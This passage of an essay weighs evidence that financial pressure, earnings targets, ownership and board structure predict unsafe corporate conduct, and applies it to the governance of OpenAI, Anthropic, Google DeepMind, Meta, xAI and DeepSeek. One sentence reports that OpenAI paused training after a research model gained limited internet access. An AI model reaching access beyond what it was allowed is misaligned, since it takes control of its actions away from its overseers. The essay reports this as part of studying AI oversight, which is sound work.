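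Cohn and Wardlaw don't regard that pattern as strong evidence of causation, so they added three natural experiments. One used a 2004 tax holiday that let companies bring foreign profits home at a low tax rate. Another used the credit freeze of 2007–2008, which hurt companies whose debts happened to fall due at the time. The last used swings in the oil price, which changed how much cash oil producers had for their other businesses. The results imply that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow lowers injuries by about 8% to 12%. The oil experiment included only 19 exposed producers, but it's hard to think of another explanation that fits three unrelated shocks.

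Companies with more debt or a higher risk of financial distress were also more likely to recall products, and their recalls were more frequent and more severe, according to *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures* by Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017). They too used sudden industry-wide drops in cash flow to help test whether the link is causal. Lenders may also contribute to unsafe conduct. According to *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023), workplace safety gets worse when a company breaches its loan terms and creditors press it to cut costs.

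Some studies cast doubt on the link between financial pressure and unsafe conduct. Cohn and Wardlaw cite a 2003 study by Filer and Golbe in which companies with more debt had fewer safety violations. *Exploring the Relationship Between Profit-Squeeze and Occupational Safety and Health* examined 77 companies and found only mixed evidence that squeezed profits lead to violations. Both studies used small samples and counted violations rather than injuries. *Exploring the Differences Between Violations and Accidents* criticizes researchers for treating the two as interchangeable without evidence. For example, cutting a training budget can lead to more injuries without breaking any rule that an inspector checks.

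### Targets, booms and owners

Companies that aren't short of money can still be under pressure to meet earnings forecasts. Caskey and Ozel's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) describes their study, which found that the injury rate was about 12% higher at companies that met or just beat analysts' forecasts than at other companies. Some companies get this result by luck, but earlier research found that this group manipulates its earnings more often than companies that beat forecasts comfortably.

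UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* describes a study of workplace injuries at 868 companies from 2002 to 2011. Companies that met their earnings forecast or beat it by no more than two cents a share had a median of 4.24 injuries per 100 employees, compared with 3.69 at the rest. Within the first group, injuries were higher where workers produced more and where managers had cut discretionary spending. This is consistent with pressured companies rushing work and skimping on training, but companies don't publish their safety budgets, so the researchers had to use discretionary spending as a proxy.

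BYU reports that its study of 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007 found a similar pattern. Accidents were most likely when an airline's profits were close to its target, and each 10% deviation from the target went with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident. This complicates Rose's result, because airlines with profits far below target were also relatively safe. One explanation is that cutting corners is most tempting when it could decide whether an airline hits its target.

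A study of metal mines may be the most relevant one for an industry with as much money as AI has now. A rise in metal prices gives a mine more cash to spend on safety, but it also makes every hour of lost production more expensive. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022) found in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* that price rises substantially increased injuries and safety violations, while shocks that only brought in more cash reduced injuries. An AI developer that has just raised billions can afford more safety testers, but in a boom it also loses more by delaying a release for testing.

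*Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) studied 244 listed companies that went private in buyouts, and found that injuries at their workplaces fell by 11% to 15% compared with similar workplaces elsewhere. This is surprising because buyers usually finance these deals by loading the company with debt, and Cohn and Wardlaw's evidence suggests that injuries rise with debt. Injuries fell less when the buyout involved more debt, so debt may still have made workplaces less safe, while other changes more than made up for it.

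One of those changes was probably relief from stock market pressure. Injuries fell most at companies that many analysts had followed and at companies with unusually high accruals, which are also an input to the F-score. An earlier draft, *Private equity buyouts and workplace safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2018), reported no such fall at companies that were already private before the buyout. *Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2022) found that safety at US coal mines deteriorated under listed owners, mainly at the mines with the largest productivity gains.

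Private ownership doesn't protect everyone, though. Kannan, Bruch and Song (2023) compared 51 hospitals that private equity firms had bought with 259 similar hospitals. Hospital-acquired conditions, mainly falls and bloodstream infections, rose 25.4% relative to the comparison group. But deaths in the hospital fell slightly, and there was no difference in deaths 30 days after discharge, according to Medical Xpress' *Private equity acquisition of hospitals may increase adverse events* (2024). *Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations* (Dixit, Philips and colleagues, 2026) found no meaningful change in hospitalizations after private equity firms bought primary care practices.

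This record suggests watching for a change in Anthropic's conduct after its November 2026 listing. It gives no reason to trust OpenAI or DeepSeek more for being private.

### Stock options, founders and boards

Stock options may encourage executives to take risks, because a falling share price costs them much less than it would if they held shares. *Throwing Caution to the Wind* (Wowak, Mannor and Wowak, 2015) found more recalls at companies where options made up more of the chief executive's pay. The study covered two industries regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration, according to Public Citizen. A recall was 35% more likely when options made up 75% of pay than when they made up 25%, according to press coverage quoted in Strategic CSR's *Stock options* (2016).

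Boards don't grant options at random, and ambitious companies may choose both option-heavy pay and riskier products. Recalls are also an ambiguous measure of safety. A recall means that a product was faulty, but also that somebody noticed and took it off the market, so a company that never recalls anything might be less safe than one that does.

The link between options and recalls was weaker when the chief executive was the company's founder, possibly because a founder who already owns a large stake has less to gain from another grant of options. This result doesn't support the idea that founder control makes risky pay more dangerous. It also doesn't show that founders run safer companies, because it concerns how they respond to options, not how many recalls their companies have overall.

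The evidence on boards is just as limited. In the buyout study, replacing the board's chair or adding directors made no difference to how much injuries fell, and injuries fell less when the new owners replaced the chief executive. The executives whom Cohn and colleagues interviewed cited closer monitoring throughout the company as a reason for the fall. This suggests looking at what information reaches the people in charge, as well as who they are. Research on the standing of risk managers in banks is also relevant, though the harm there is mostly financial.

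### Texas City and the 737 MAX

Studies of thousands of workplaces don't show what managers knew or why they went ahead. Accident inquiries can, but they only cover companies that had accidents, and many companies that didn't were probably under similar pressure.

In March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. According to Cohn and Wardlaw, the US Chemical Safety Board partly blamed a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve. The Board and an independent panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker also found that BP had relied too heavily on its personal injury rate, which counts accidents such as falls and cuts. That rate was low, but it didn't measure process safety (the prevention of leaks, fires and explosions), which was poor at the refinery.

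Much of the research on safety relies on injury rates, which can miss the risk of a disaster. Cohn and Wardlaw, Caskey and Ozel, and the buyout researchers all use this measure, and the most common workplace injuries are sprains, bruises and cuts. BP's Texas City refinery had a good injury rate shortly before it exploded. An AI company could make BP's mistake by treating a falling rate of offensive chatbot replies as evidence that it can control a model capable of hacking other companies.

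Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. Investigators for the US House transportation committee concluded in 2020 that competition with Airbus had created pressure to cut costs and stay on schedule, and that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the software from regulators, airlines and pilots.

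The board's role is less certain. Shareholders sued Boeing's directors, alleging that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that the board had no regular process for discussing it. A Delaware judge let the main claim proceed in 2021. The directors then settled without admitting wrongdoing, so the allegations never went to trial.

Boeing reported record revenue in 2018, the year of the first crash. The SEC later accused it of misleading investors about the aircraft's safety, and Boeing paid $200 million in 2022 to settle, without admitting or denying the findings. But Boeing made the statements in question after that crash, so a check for investor fraud before it would not have found them. The earlier failure concerned what Boeing told regulators and pilots, which a company's accounts don't show.

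### What carries over to AI

There is a fairly strong case that evidence about short-term pressure applies to AI companies. Testing a model takes time and money before release, and its benefit, when it works, is that an incident doesn't happen. Managers at an AI company therefore face much the same temptation as the managers Cohn and Wardlaw describe. But OpenAI and DeepSeek have no listed shares to protect, so a promised launch date or a rival's new model may put more pressure on them than a quarterly forecast.

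Suppressed bad news should be a sign of unsafe conduct as well as fraud, because managers can't fix a problem they never hear about. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2024) studied US states that barred employers from firing workers for whistleblowing or for claiming compensation for an injury. These protections substantially reduced injuries, and their spread explains 14% of the fall in fatal injury rates between 1979 and 1994. This is stronger evidence than most of the studies of companies, because the protections came from state law rather than from companies that already cared about safety.

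Weak challenge to leaders probably matters for safety too, because a leader who has misjudged a danger needs someone with the knowledge and authority to object. This applies to AI companies as much as to aircraft manufacturers. But the safety evidence is mostly cases like Boeing, and the research doesn't establish which board structures provide someone who can do this.

The comparison is weaker when nobody understands the hazard. Airlines know a lot about which maintenance prevents crashes, so more money can buy more safety. An AI developer may not know which test would reveal a dangerous capability, or how to remove it afterward, so healthy finances are less reassuring than they would be at an airline. Defining failure by what a company does once it knows of a danger avoids some of this problem, but leaves out companies that never looked for the danger.

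AI also differs in who gets hurt. When employees are injured, the company bears some of the cost through lost work, higher insurance premiums or higher wages. Caskey and Ozel found that earnings pressure was less strongly linked to injuries where unions were strong, where injuries cost more in insurance, and where the company relied on government contracts. These restraints are weaker when the victims are outside the company. UCLA Anderson Review cites a 2022 study by Thomas and colleagues in which US companies under pressure to meet forecasts released 15% more toxins into the environment. If an AI company's mistakes mainly hurt outsiders, pressure could be more dangerous there than the injury studies suggest.

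The hardest case is a leader who sincerely believes that moving fast is safer. Such a person might keep honest accounts, live modestly and still release a model over the testers' objections, so looking for signs of dishonesty would not reveal the problem. Looking for signs of pressure and a lack of challenge to decisions could still help, because a sincere leader can be wrong and may find it easier to dismiss a bad test result when delay seems dangerous.

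Even where signs of fraud also predict unsafe conduct, most of the measured effects are small. If companies that barely meet forecasts have 12% more injuries, the likelihood ratio is at most about 1.12, which turns a 10% chance of failure into 11%. A 35% increase in the chance of a recall gives a ratio of at most 1.35, which turns 10% into 13%. The F-score's ratio of 1.9 for misstatements is much higher than either. These figures could understate the effect on serious decisions, since injury rates include many minor accidents. But nobody has measured how much financial pressure changes the chance that an AI company will hide a danger.

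| Signs | Direct evidence on safety | Main weakness for judging AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| High debt or little cash | Airline accidents, workplace injuries and recalls | No clear effect at the largest airlines |
| Pressure to meet short-term targets | Workplace injuries, airline accidents and pollution | Targets at private AI companies are hard to see |
| Booming demand | Injuries and violations at metal mines | One industry with well-known hazards |
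| Pay weighted toward stock options | Recalls in two regulated industries | Recalls also show that somebody acted |
| Retaliation against people who report problems | Fewer injuries after states restricted it | The study tested laws, not differences between companies |
| False or unreliable accounts | Safety penalties and restatements tend to occur at the same companies | Likelihood ratio of only about 1.2 |
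| Founder control and weak boards | Very little beyond individual cases | Nearly all the statistical evidence concerns fraud |
| Lavish spending and the leader's private conduct | None in these studies | The evidence concerns fraud and other financial misconduct |

Signs from the last two rows can still count, but with less weight. Suppose a certain kind of board doubles the odds of fraud, and an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that it is equally informative about safety and a 50% chance that it is uninformative. Averaging the likelihood ratios for the two cases, 2 and 1, gives 1.5, which raises a 10% chance of a safety failure to about 14%. A ratio of 2 would raise it to about 18%.

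## Find out who can overrule the founder or chief executive

A chief executive who misjudges a danger, or decides to hide one, can go ahead unless someone else has the power to stop them. Research on accidents doesn't establish which boards include such a person. Research on fraud is more useful, because accounting researchers have compared the boards of dishonest and honest companies since the 1990s.

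### Boards at companies that committed fraud

*An empirical analysis of the relation between the board of director composition* (Beasley, 1996) compared 75 US companies that had committed fraud with 75 that hadn't, matched by size, industry, stock exchange and period. The companies without fraud had a significantly higher share of outside directors (those who didn't work at the company). They had more fully independent directors and more "grey" directors, outsiders with some tie to the company, such as former employees. Having an audit committee made no significant difference. Fraud was less likely where outside directors owned more shares, had served longer and sat on fewer other boards.

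*Board Composition and Corporate Fraud*, by Uzun, Szewczyk and Varma (2004), found a similar pattern in a larger sample. It compared 133 companies accused of fraud between 1978 and 2001 with 133 others of similar size in the same industries. The accused companies had fewer independent directors on the board and on its audit, pay and nominating committees, according to Accounting Today's *Study: Independent Directors Discourage Fraud* (2004).

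*Causes and Consequences of Earnings Manipulation* (Dechow, Sloan and Sweeney, 1996) compared more than 90 companies that had faced SEC enforcement over their earnings with similar companies that hadn't. At the companies that manipulated their earnings, managers were more likely to dominate the board, and the chief executive was more likely to chair it and to have founded the company. These companies were also less likely to have an audit committee, which conflicts with Beasley's result. The Treadway Commission, which studied fraudulent accounts in the US, reported that 69% of the public companies in SEC fraud cases from 1981 to 1986 had an audit committee, but that figure can't settle the disagreement without the percentage for honest companies.

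*Corporate Governance and Accounting Scandals* (Agrawal and Chadha, 2005) compared each of 159 US companies that restated their earnings in 2000 or 2001 with a company of similar size in the same industry. The independence of the board and the audit committee was unrelated to restatements. Restatements were less common where an independent director had financial expertise, and more common where the chief executive belonged to the founding family.

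The result on expertise suggests asking whether any outside director at an AI company knows enough to challenge a safety test. A director who can spot a suspicious balance sheet may be unable to judge a model's evaluation. Nobody has measured whether AI expertise on a board makes a company safer, so this suggestion extrapolates from accounting.

*CEO Connectedness and Corporate Fraud* (Khanna, Kim and Lu, 2015) measured the share of top executives and directors who got their jobs during the chief executive's tenure. Where that share was higher, fraud was more likely, detection was less likely, and chief executives were less likely to lose their jobs if the fraud came out. Ties through past employers, education or social clubs had no significant effect. Knowing that a chief executive chose a director is therefore more informative than knowing that the two attended the same university.

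This measure works poorly for founders who have been in charge from the start. Nearly every executive and director at Meta arrived under Mark Zuckerberg, as is true of any company whose founder never left, whether or not the company is sound.

### Why most boards look alike

The link between a board's makeup and fraud is weaker in later data. *Fraudulent Financial Reporting: 1998–2007* (Beasley, Carcello, Hermanson and Neal, 2010) examined 347 alleged frauds for COSO, a US organization that publishes guidance on internal controls. It found relatively few differences between the boards of fraud companies and those of similar companies without fraud, and some of those differences were the opposite of what was expected. Top managers were still usually implicated, with the SEC naming the chief executive, the finance chief or both in 89% of the cases.

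New rules may explain part of this. After Enron, US law required listed companies to have fully independent audit committees, and the main stock exchanges required most companies to have a majority of independent directors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before the rules insiders held most board seats at 60% of the companies that later committed fraud and at 40% of the others. An insider-dominated board would then have had a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the rules cut both figures to almost zero, almost no companies would show this sign, even if the new directors were just as reluctant to object as the old ones. A founder's old friend or a director who never reads the board papers can still meet the formal definition of independence.

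Founder-friendly share structures are now too common to be a strong warning sign of failure. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock. If about 48% of sound companies have such a structure, its likelihood ratio can't exceed about 2.1, even if every company that later fails has one. That would raise a 10% chance of failure to 19% at most. Ritter also found that technology companies with several share classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. This suggests that investors often do well under founder control, but it isn't evidence about safety.

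According to *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance* (Adams, Almeida and Ferreira, 2005), founder control could produce both outcomes because nobody tempers the best or worst ideas of a person who decides alone. The paper found that stock returns were more variable at companies with powerful chief executives. It counted chief executives as more powerful if they had founded the company, held several top titles or were the only insider on the board.

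Greater variability is worse for safety than for investors. An investor who owns shares in many companies can offset the losers with the winners, but one very careful AI developer can't undo another's dangerous release. Suppose safety performance follows a bell curve and a company fails if it falls more than two standard deviations below the average. About 2.3% of companies would fail. If powerful leaders widened the spread by a quarter without changing the average, about 5.5% of their companies would fall below the same threshold. This calculation assumes that safety varies as stock returns do, which nobody has tested.

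### Risk managers who can refuse

Bank risk managers are the closest parallel to AI safety staff because their job is to object to profitable risks. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) built an index of how much standing risk managers had at large US banking groups. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive, was among its best-paid people, and had pay closer to the chief executive's. It also scored higher if the board's risk committee had experienced members and met often.

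Banks with high scores before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it and less exposure to extreme losses. In data from 1995 to 2010, higher scores were also followed by a lower risk of extreme losses the next year. A cautious bank might both promote its risk manager and avoid reckless lending, so giving the risk manager a more senior title may not help by itself. Still, the index comes much closer to measuring whether someone can overrule the chief executive than the share of independent directors does.

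An outsider could ask whether an AI company's head of safety is a senior executive and can take an objection to the directors without going through the chief executive. A stricter test is whether a release has to wait until the directors have heard the objection. Job titles and reporting lines are sometimes public, but pay usually isn't. The comparison with banks is imperfect because a bank's risk manager can draw on decades of data about which loans go bad, while a safety team judging a new model often has nothing similar. The safety team may need more authority than the risk manager, since it will often have to object without proof.

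### The firing of Sam Altman

Anyone assessing an AI company can ask who appoints and removes the directors, who decides shareholder votes, who can halt a release, and whether anyone has used these powers against the wishes of the people in charge. OpenAI's experience in 2023 is the main reason to ask the last question.

In November 2023, a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, and investors had no vote on its members. On November 17, the board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. It had the legal right to do so, but it gave the public few details and had not prepared staff or investors. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman and the employees who wanted to follow him.

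*Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft after the board fired Altman. Many were loyal to him, and they also had money at stake, because a planned sale would have let staff cash in shares at a much higher valuation. Altman returned four days after the firing, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

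People still dispute why the board removed Altman. Gioino cites reports that safety concerns were part of the reason. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that an independent review attributed the removal to a breakdown in trust instead. According to OpenAI's summary of that review, the board had acted within its discretion, but Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Former directors later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which Musk lost in May 2026, that Altman had misled them.

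The board's legal power wasn't enough because the company couldn't function without the staff and the money. The Harvard law professor Jesse Fried thinks the attempt to remove Altman backfired because he is still in charge, the directors who cared most about safety have gone, and prominent safety researchers have left. That fairly describes what followed, but it doesn't show that safety would have fared better if the board had done nothing.

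Fried and Idan Reiter compare OpenAI with the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could override it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced that they would not renew the Israeli licensee's agreement. The following year, Unilever overrode them and gave the licensee permanent rights. There is very little history to learn from, because Fried and Reiter count only three companies that have ever given guardians of a social mission power over investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

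Both boards made a decision that gave powerful people a strong reason to fight back. A power to delay one model for a month might be easier to use, since fewer people would quit over it. An outsider should therefore give more weight to modest powers that directors use routinely than to a power to fire the chief executive, because directors who use that power might lose their own seats.

### Who can stop OpenAI now

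OpenAI's commercial arm became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of it and can appoint and remove all of the corporation's directors. Stokel-Walker describes an agreement with California's attorney general that lets the foundation's Safety and Security Committee order changes to safety procedures or halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

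Usually, however, the chief executive, Altman, or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, after an internal Safety Advisory Group has assessed its risks and recommended safeguards. To stop a release, the committee has to overrule that decision, probably while relying heavily on information from the managers who made the decision.

Nearly every foundation director also sits on the company's board, so the foundation would mostly be checking its own members. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." But Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. Both are AI researchers, so the foundation has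 at least two directors who could question a test result themselves.

Fried told Gioino that these directors are no more constrained than those of 2023, and that Altman selected the current board. If he did, the findings of Khanna, Kim and Lu count against OpenAI, even though the foundation formally appoints the directors.

OpenAI did pause some work twice in 2026. In August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. It also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It has since required a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

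These pauses are good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes accept a delay for safety. They are weaker evidence about who can overrule Altman, because a chief executive can order a pause without being forced to. Much better evidence would be a release that Altman wanted and the safety committee blocked.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic divides control between its seven co-founders and a group of outsiders called the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* presents the trust as a way to make directors accountable to the public, which the company's status as a public benefit corporation doesn't do.

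The trust's power has grown. At first it elected one of five directors and was due to elect a majority as time passed or the company raised more money (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). Since February 2026 it has had the right to elect four of seven (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026), although one of those four seats requires additional approval.

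The founders control most other shareholder decisions. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share, which the founders own through a jointly held company. It carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The share gives no right to profits, and selling more stock doesn't dilute its votes. Before the listing, the founders also owned about 240 million ordinary shares each, roughly a tenth of the company between them, so together they hold more than 50.1% of the general vote.

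No single founder controls the special share. If most of the founders can't agree on how to use it, its votes split in the same proportions as the ordinary shares' votes, as Lichtenberg explains. The special share disappears once the jointly held company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, therefore has less power over shareholder votes than Zuckerberg has at Meta, at least formally. Amazon and Google, which own 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic, have no general votes.

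The trust's four directors should be able to outvote the other three, but a trust can lose its majority by leaving a seat empty, and this happened for part of 2026. One of the trust's directors resigned in May, and the seat was still empty in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, and the chief executive could break ties.

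The trustees' independence is also open to question. The founders helped select the original trustees, and trustees now choose their successors, but they must notify the board's nominating committee before appointing anyone. Companies listed on Nasdaq normally need independent directors in charge of nominations, but Anthropic qualifies for an exemption because the trust controls its board. It used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The notice gives management a chance to object early, though not to veto the appointment.

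*Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that one trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. If trustees regularly took jobs at the company, they would have a reason to stay on good terms with a possible future employer, though one such move doesn't show that anyone had been lenient with the company. Anthropic (2026) says that its trustees hold no equity and are independent of management and investors.

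Anthropic also shows how little some formal signs reveal. Its chair, Daniela Amodei, is the chief executive's sister, a co-founder and a senior executive. The company would still pass the test for combined roles that Dechow, Sloan and Sweeney used, because the chief executive does not chair the board. The lead independent director, Reed Hastings, is an outsider who co-founded Netflix.

It is less clear who could halt a release. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, under the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise, and they receive advance notice of certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. If they dislike a decision, their main recourse is to the directors they elect. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version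 of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can block important decisions under undisclosed terms, but it was published before the prospectus.

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan's experience with drug trials is relevant, but neither man is an AI researcher. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen any explicit requirement that the board decide whether to release a dangerous model. OpenAI's written rules are clearer on this question than Anthropic's prospectus.

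People outside the trust may also be able to overrule it. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued before the listing that stockholders could apparently change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic hadn't shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. In June 2026, Fried said a large enough majority of investors had a "kill switch" over the trust. He saw this as an advantage because he thought trustees who feared removal wouldn't do anything as drastic as OpenAI's board did.

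*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can now overrule the trust. Employees hold a special class of stock that votes only on a limited set of matters. If this is right, employees would decide a serious dispute between the founders and the trust. Employees also decided the outcome at OpenAI in 2023, but at Anthropic the formal rules would give them that role. Most would have a financial interest in the company's growth and would also see its safety work more clearly than any outside investor, and it is hard to predict which would affect their votes more.

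Nobody outside the company has seen the trust force a decision on unwilling founders. Anthropic plans to publish an annual review of its progress, and its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with commentary from the trust. Criticism of a specific decision in that commentary would be real evidence that the trust is independent. Praise would be weak evidence, because trustees controlled by the company would write it as readily as trustees who were satisfied with its decisions.

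### Alphabet, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

Google DeepMind has no shareholders of its own because it is part of Alphabet. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, gave up their executive jobs in 2019, but filings have for years shown that together they hold just over half of the votes, so they can decide who sits on the board if they agree. DeepMind once sought more legal independence so that Google alone would not control its most powerful systems. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had rejected the idea after years of talks. This is one of the few documented cases in which an AI laboratory asked for a check on its owner and was refused.

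Zuckerberg chairs Meta's board, runs the company and holds about 60% of its votes through shares that carry ten votes each, so the other shareholders cannot outvote him even if they all vote together. In several years, most outside shareholders supported proposals to give every share one vote, but the proposals failed. Meta's directors can object or resign, but Zuckerberg can replace them.

Musk runs SpaceX, which owns xAI, and SpaceX's share structure gives him control of its shareholder votes. xAI began as a public benefit corporation with a stated public purpose, but dropped that status in 2024 after about a year. This supports the earlier point that legal form is little evidence either way unless someone other than the founder can enforce it.

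DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, controls the company, and its public documents contain little about who could object to him. At Alibaba, a partnership made up mostly of senior managers can nominate a majority of the directors. As with Anthropic's trust, a separate body fills most of the board, but at Alibaba that power belongs to insiders. Government officials can also overrule Chinese companies, and outsiders may never learn that they did.

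| Company | Who chooses directors | Who decides general shareholder votes | Who can halt a release | Evidence from use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | No single majority holder | Chief executive, or the foundation's safety committee | Board fired Altman in 2023 and had to reverse; two pauses in 2026 |
| Anthropic | Trust elects four, founders' share decides three | Co-founders together | Unclear from the prospectus | No known case of the trust overruling the founders |
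| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's shareholders, mainly Page and Brin | Page and Brin, if they agree | Management | Google reportedly refused DeepMind more independence |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg | Management, under Zuckerberg | Outside shareholders' proposals failed |
| xAI | Musk, through SpaceX | Musk | Management, under Musk | Dropped its public benefit status |
| DeepSeek | Liang | Liang | Management, under Liang | Little public record |
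| Alibaba | Managers' partnership nominates a majority | Shareholders, one vote per share | Management | Little public record |

### When founder control protects safety

Critics point out that a founder with a majority of votes can ignore a warning and replace the directors who gave it. Founders answer that the majority lets them delay a profitable model without investors removing them. Anthropic prepared to give its founders extra votes to help insulate them from shareholder pressure, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*.

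The studies of buyouts and coal mines give the founders' argument some support. They suggest that short-term pressure from shareholders makes companies less safe, so protection from shareholders could help. But the studies compared different kinds of owner and didn't test whether a listed company becomes safer when its founder can't lose a vote.

Protection from investors helps safety only if the founders want to use it for that. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays down both the danger of its technology and the company's willingness to pay for safety. A prospectus is partly a sales document, so its tone is weak evidence about what the founders will do. Founders can also feel pressure from rivals, or from their own belief that they have to develop the technology first, and no share structure removes that pressure.

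A company can protect itself from investors and still keep a check on its founders, as Anthropic appears to be trying to do. Its investors can't outvote the founders, but a separate trust elects most of the board. Meta has the same protection from investors but no equivalent trust. This is a reason to judge Anthropic's structure less harshly than Meta's, but only a modest one until the trust has prevailed in a disagreement with the founders.

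Without better data, founder control should barely change an estimate of safety. Suppose an observer thinks founder control is equally likely to have a likelihood ratio for failure of 1.5, because it removes a check, or 0.7, because it protects careful founders. The average ratio is 1.1, which raises a 10% chance of failure to only 11%. A documented refusal deserves more weight, such as a committee delaying a launch the chief executive wanted, or a director opposing a release and still being on the board a year later.

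## Measure the pressure from growth, valuation and financing

A board's power to refuse matters most when executives have a strong reason to take a risk, and at AI companies that reason is often financial. Investors have paid prices for shares in OpenAI and Anthropic that only extraordinary growth can justify, and both companies have promised suppliers far more money than they have.

### When no honest result can justify the share price

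The finance professor Michael Jensen described the danger of overvaluation in *Agency Costs of Overvalued Equity* (2005). He calls a company overvalued when only luck could produce results good enough to justify its share price. A hypothetical company that investors value at $100 billion would be overvalued by $40 billion if its best honest plan were worth $60 billion.

The chief executive could admit that the shares are overpriced, but the price would then fall by 40%, employees would lose much of their savings, shareholders might sue, and the board might look for somebody more optimistic. Keeping quiet is easier, so the company tries to grow enough to justify its share price. The high price lets it raise money cheaply, and managers use the money to buy other companies and start large projects that look like growth. Nobody has lied at this stage, but many of these acquisitions and projects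 fail.

Results then begin to fall short of forecasts. Managers delay some costs and book some of next quarter's sales early, which makes next quarter's target harder to reach. After enough quarters, they can meet the target only by inventing figures. Jensen's main example is Enron, which investors valued at nearly $70 billion at its peak. Jensen thought it was a viable business worth about $30 billion, and that its executives destroyed it while trying to defend the excess valuation.

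Some of the usual restraints on managers don't work when a company's shares are overvalued. A buyer can make money by taking over a badly run company whose shares are cheap, but not one whose shares are too expensive. Paying executives in shares makes the problem worse. Jensen therefore puts the responsibility on boards, and on chief executives who are willing to tell investors that the price is too high.

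The risky bets matter more for safety than the invented figures, because one such bet could be releasing a powerful model before the testers have finished.

The argument is hard to apply because nobody can be sure that a company is overvalued until later. Amazon's shares lost more than 90% of their value after the dot-com boom but eventually rose to many times their 1999 price. An outsider can still estimate what results would justify a valuation. PitchBook (2026) estimated that, to justify the $965 billion at which investors valued it in May 2026, Anthropic would need $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030 and would have to keep 40% to 50% of it after the direct costs of providing its service.

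Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $68 billion at an annual rate, so it would have to grow five to seven times. But its shares closed their first day of trading, November 19, at a price that valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). If the required revenue rises in proportion to the valuation, it is now about $630 billion to $820 billion. Anthropic might manage that, since its quarterly revenue had grown twelvefold in a year, but even fivefold growth by 2030 could disappoint its shareholders.

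### Why fraud grows in booms

Jensen's argument is about one company's share price. *Booms, Busts, and Fraud* (Povel, Singh and Winton, 2007) uses a mathematical model to explain why many companies might turn to fraud at the same time. Investors in the model see each company's public report and can pay to check whether it is true.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a check costs $10 for every $100 invested, and that an investor loses the whole $100 on a bad company. If one in five companies with good reports is bad, checking saves $20 on average and is worth the cost. If investors believe that only one in twenty is bad, they expect checking to save only $5, so they don't check. A weak company can then raise money by faking a good report. Investors discover the fakes when the boom ends and they start checking again.

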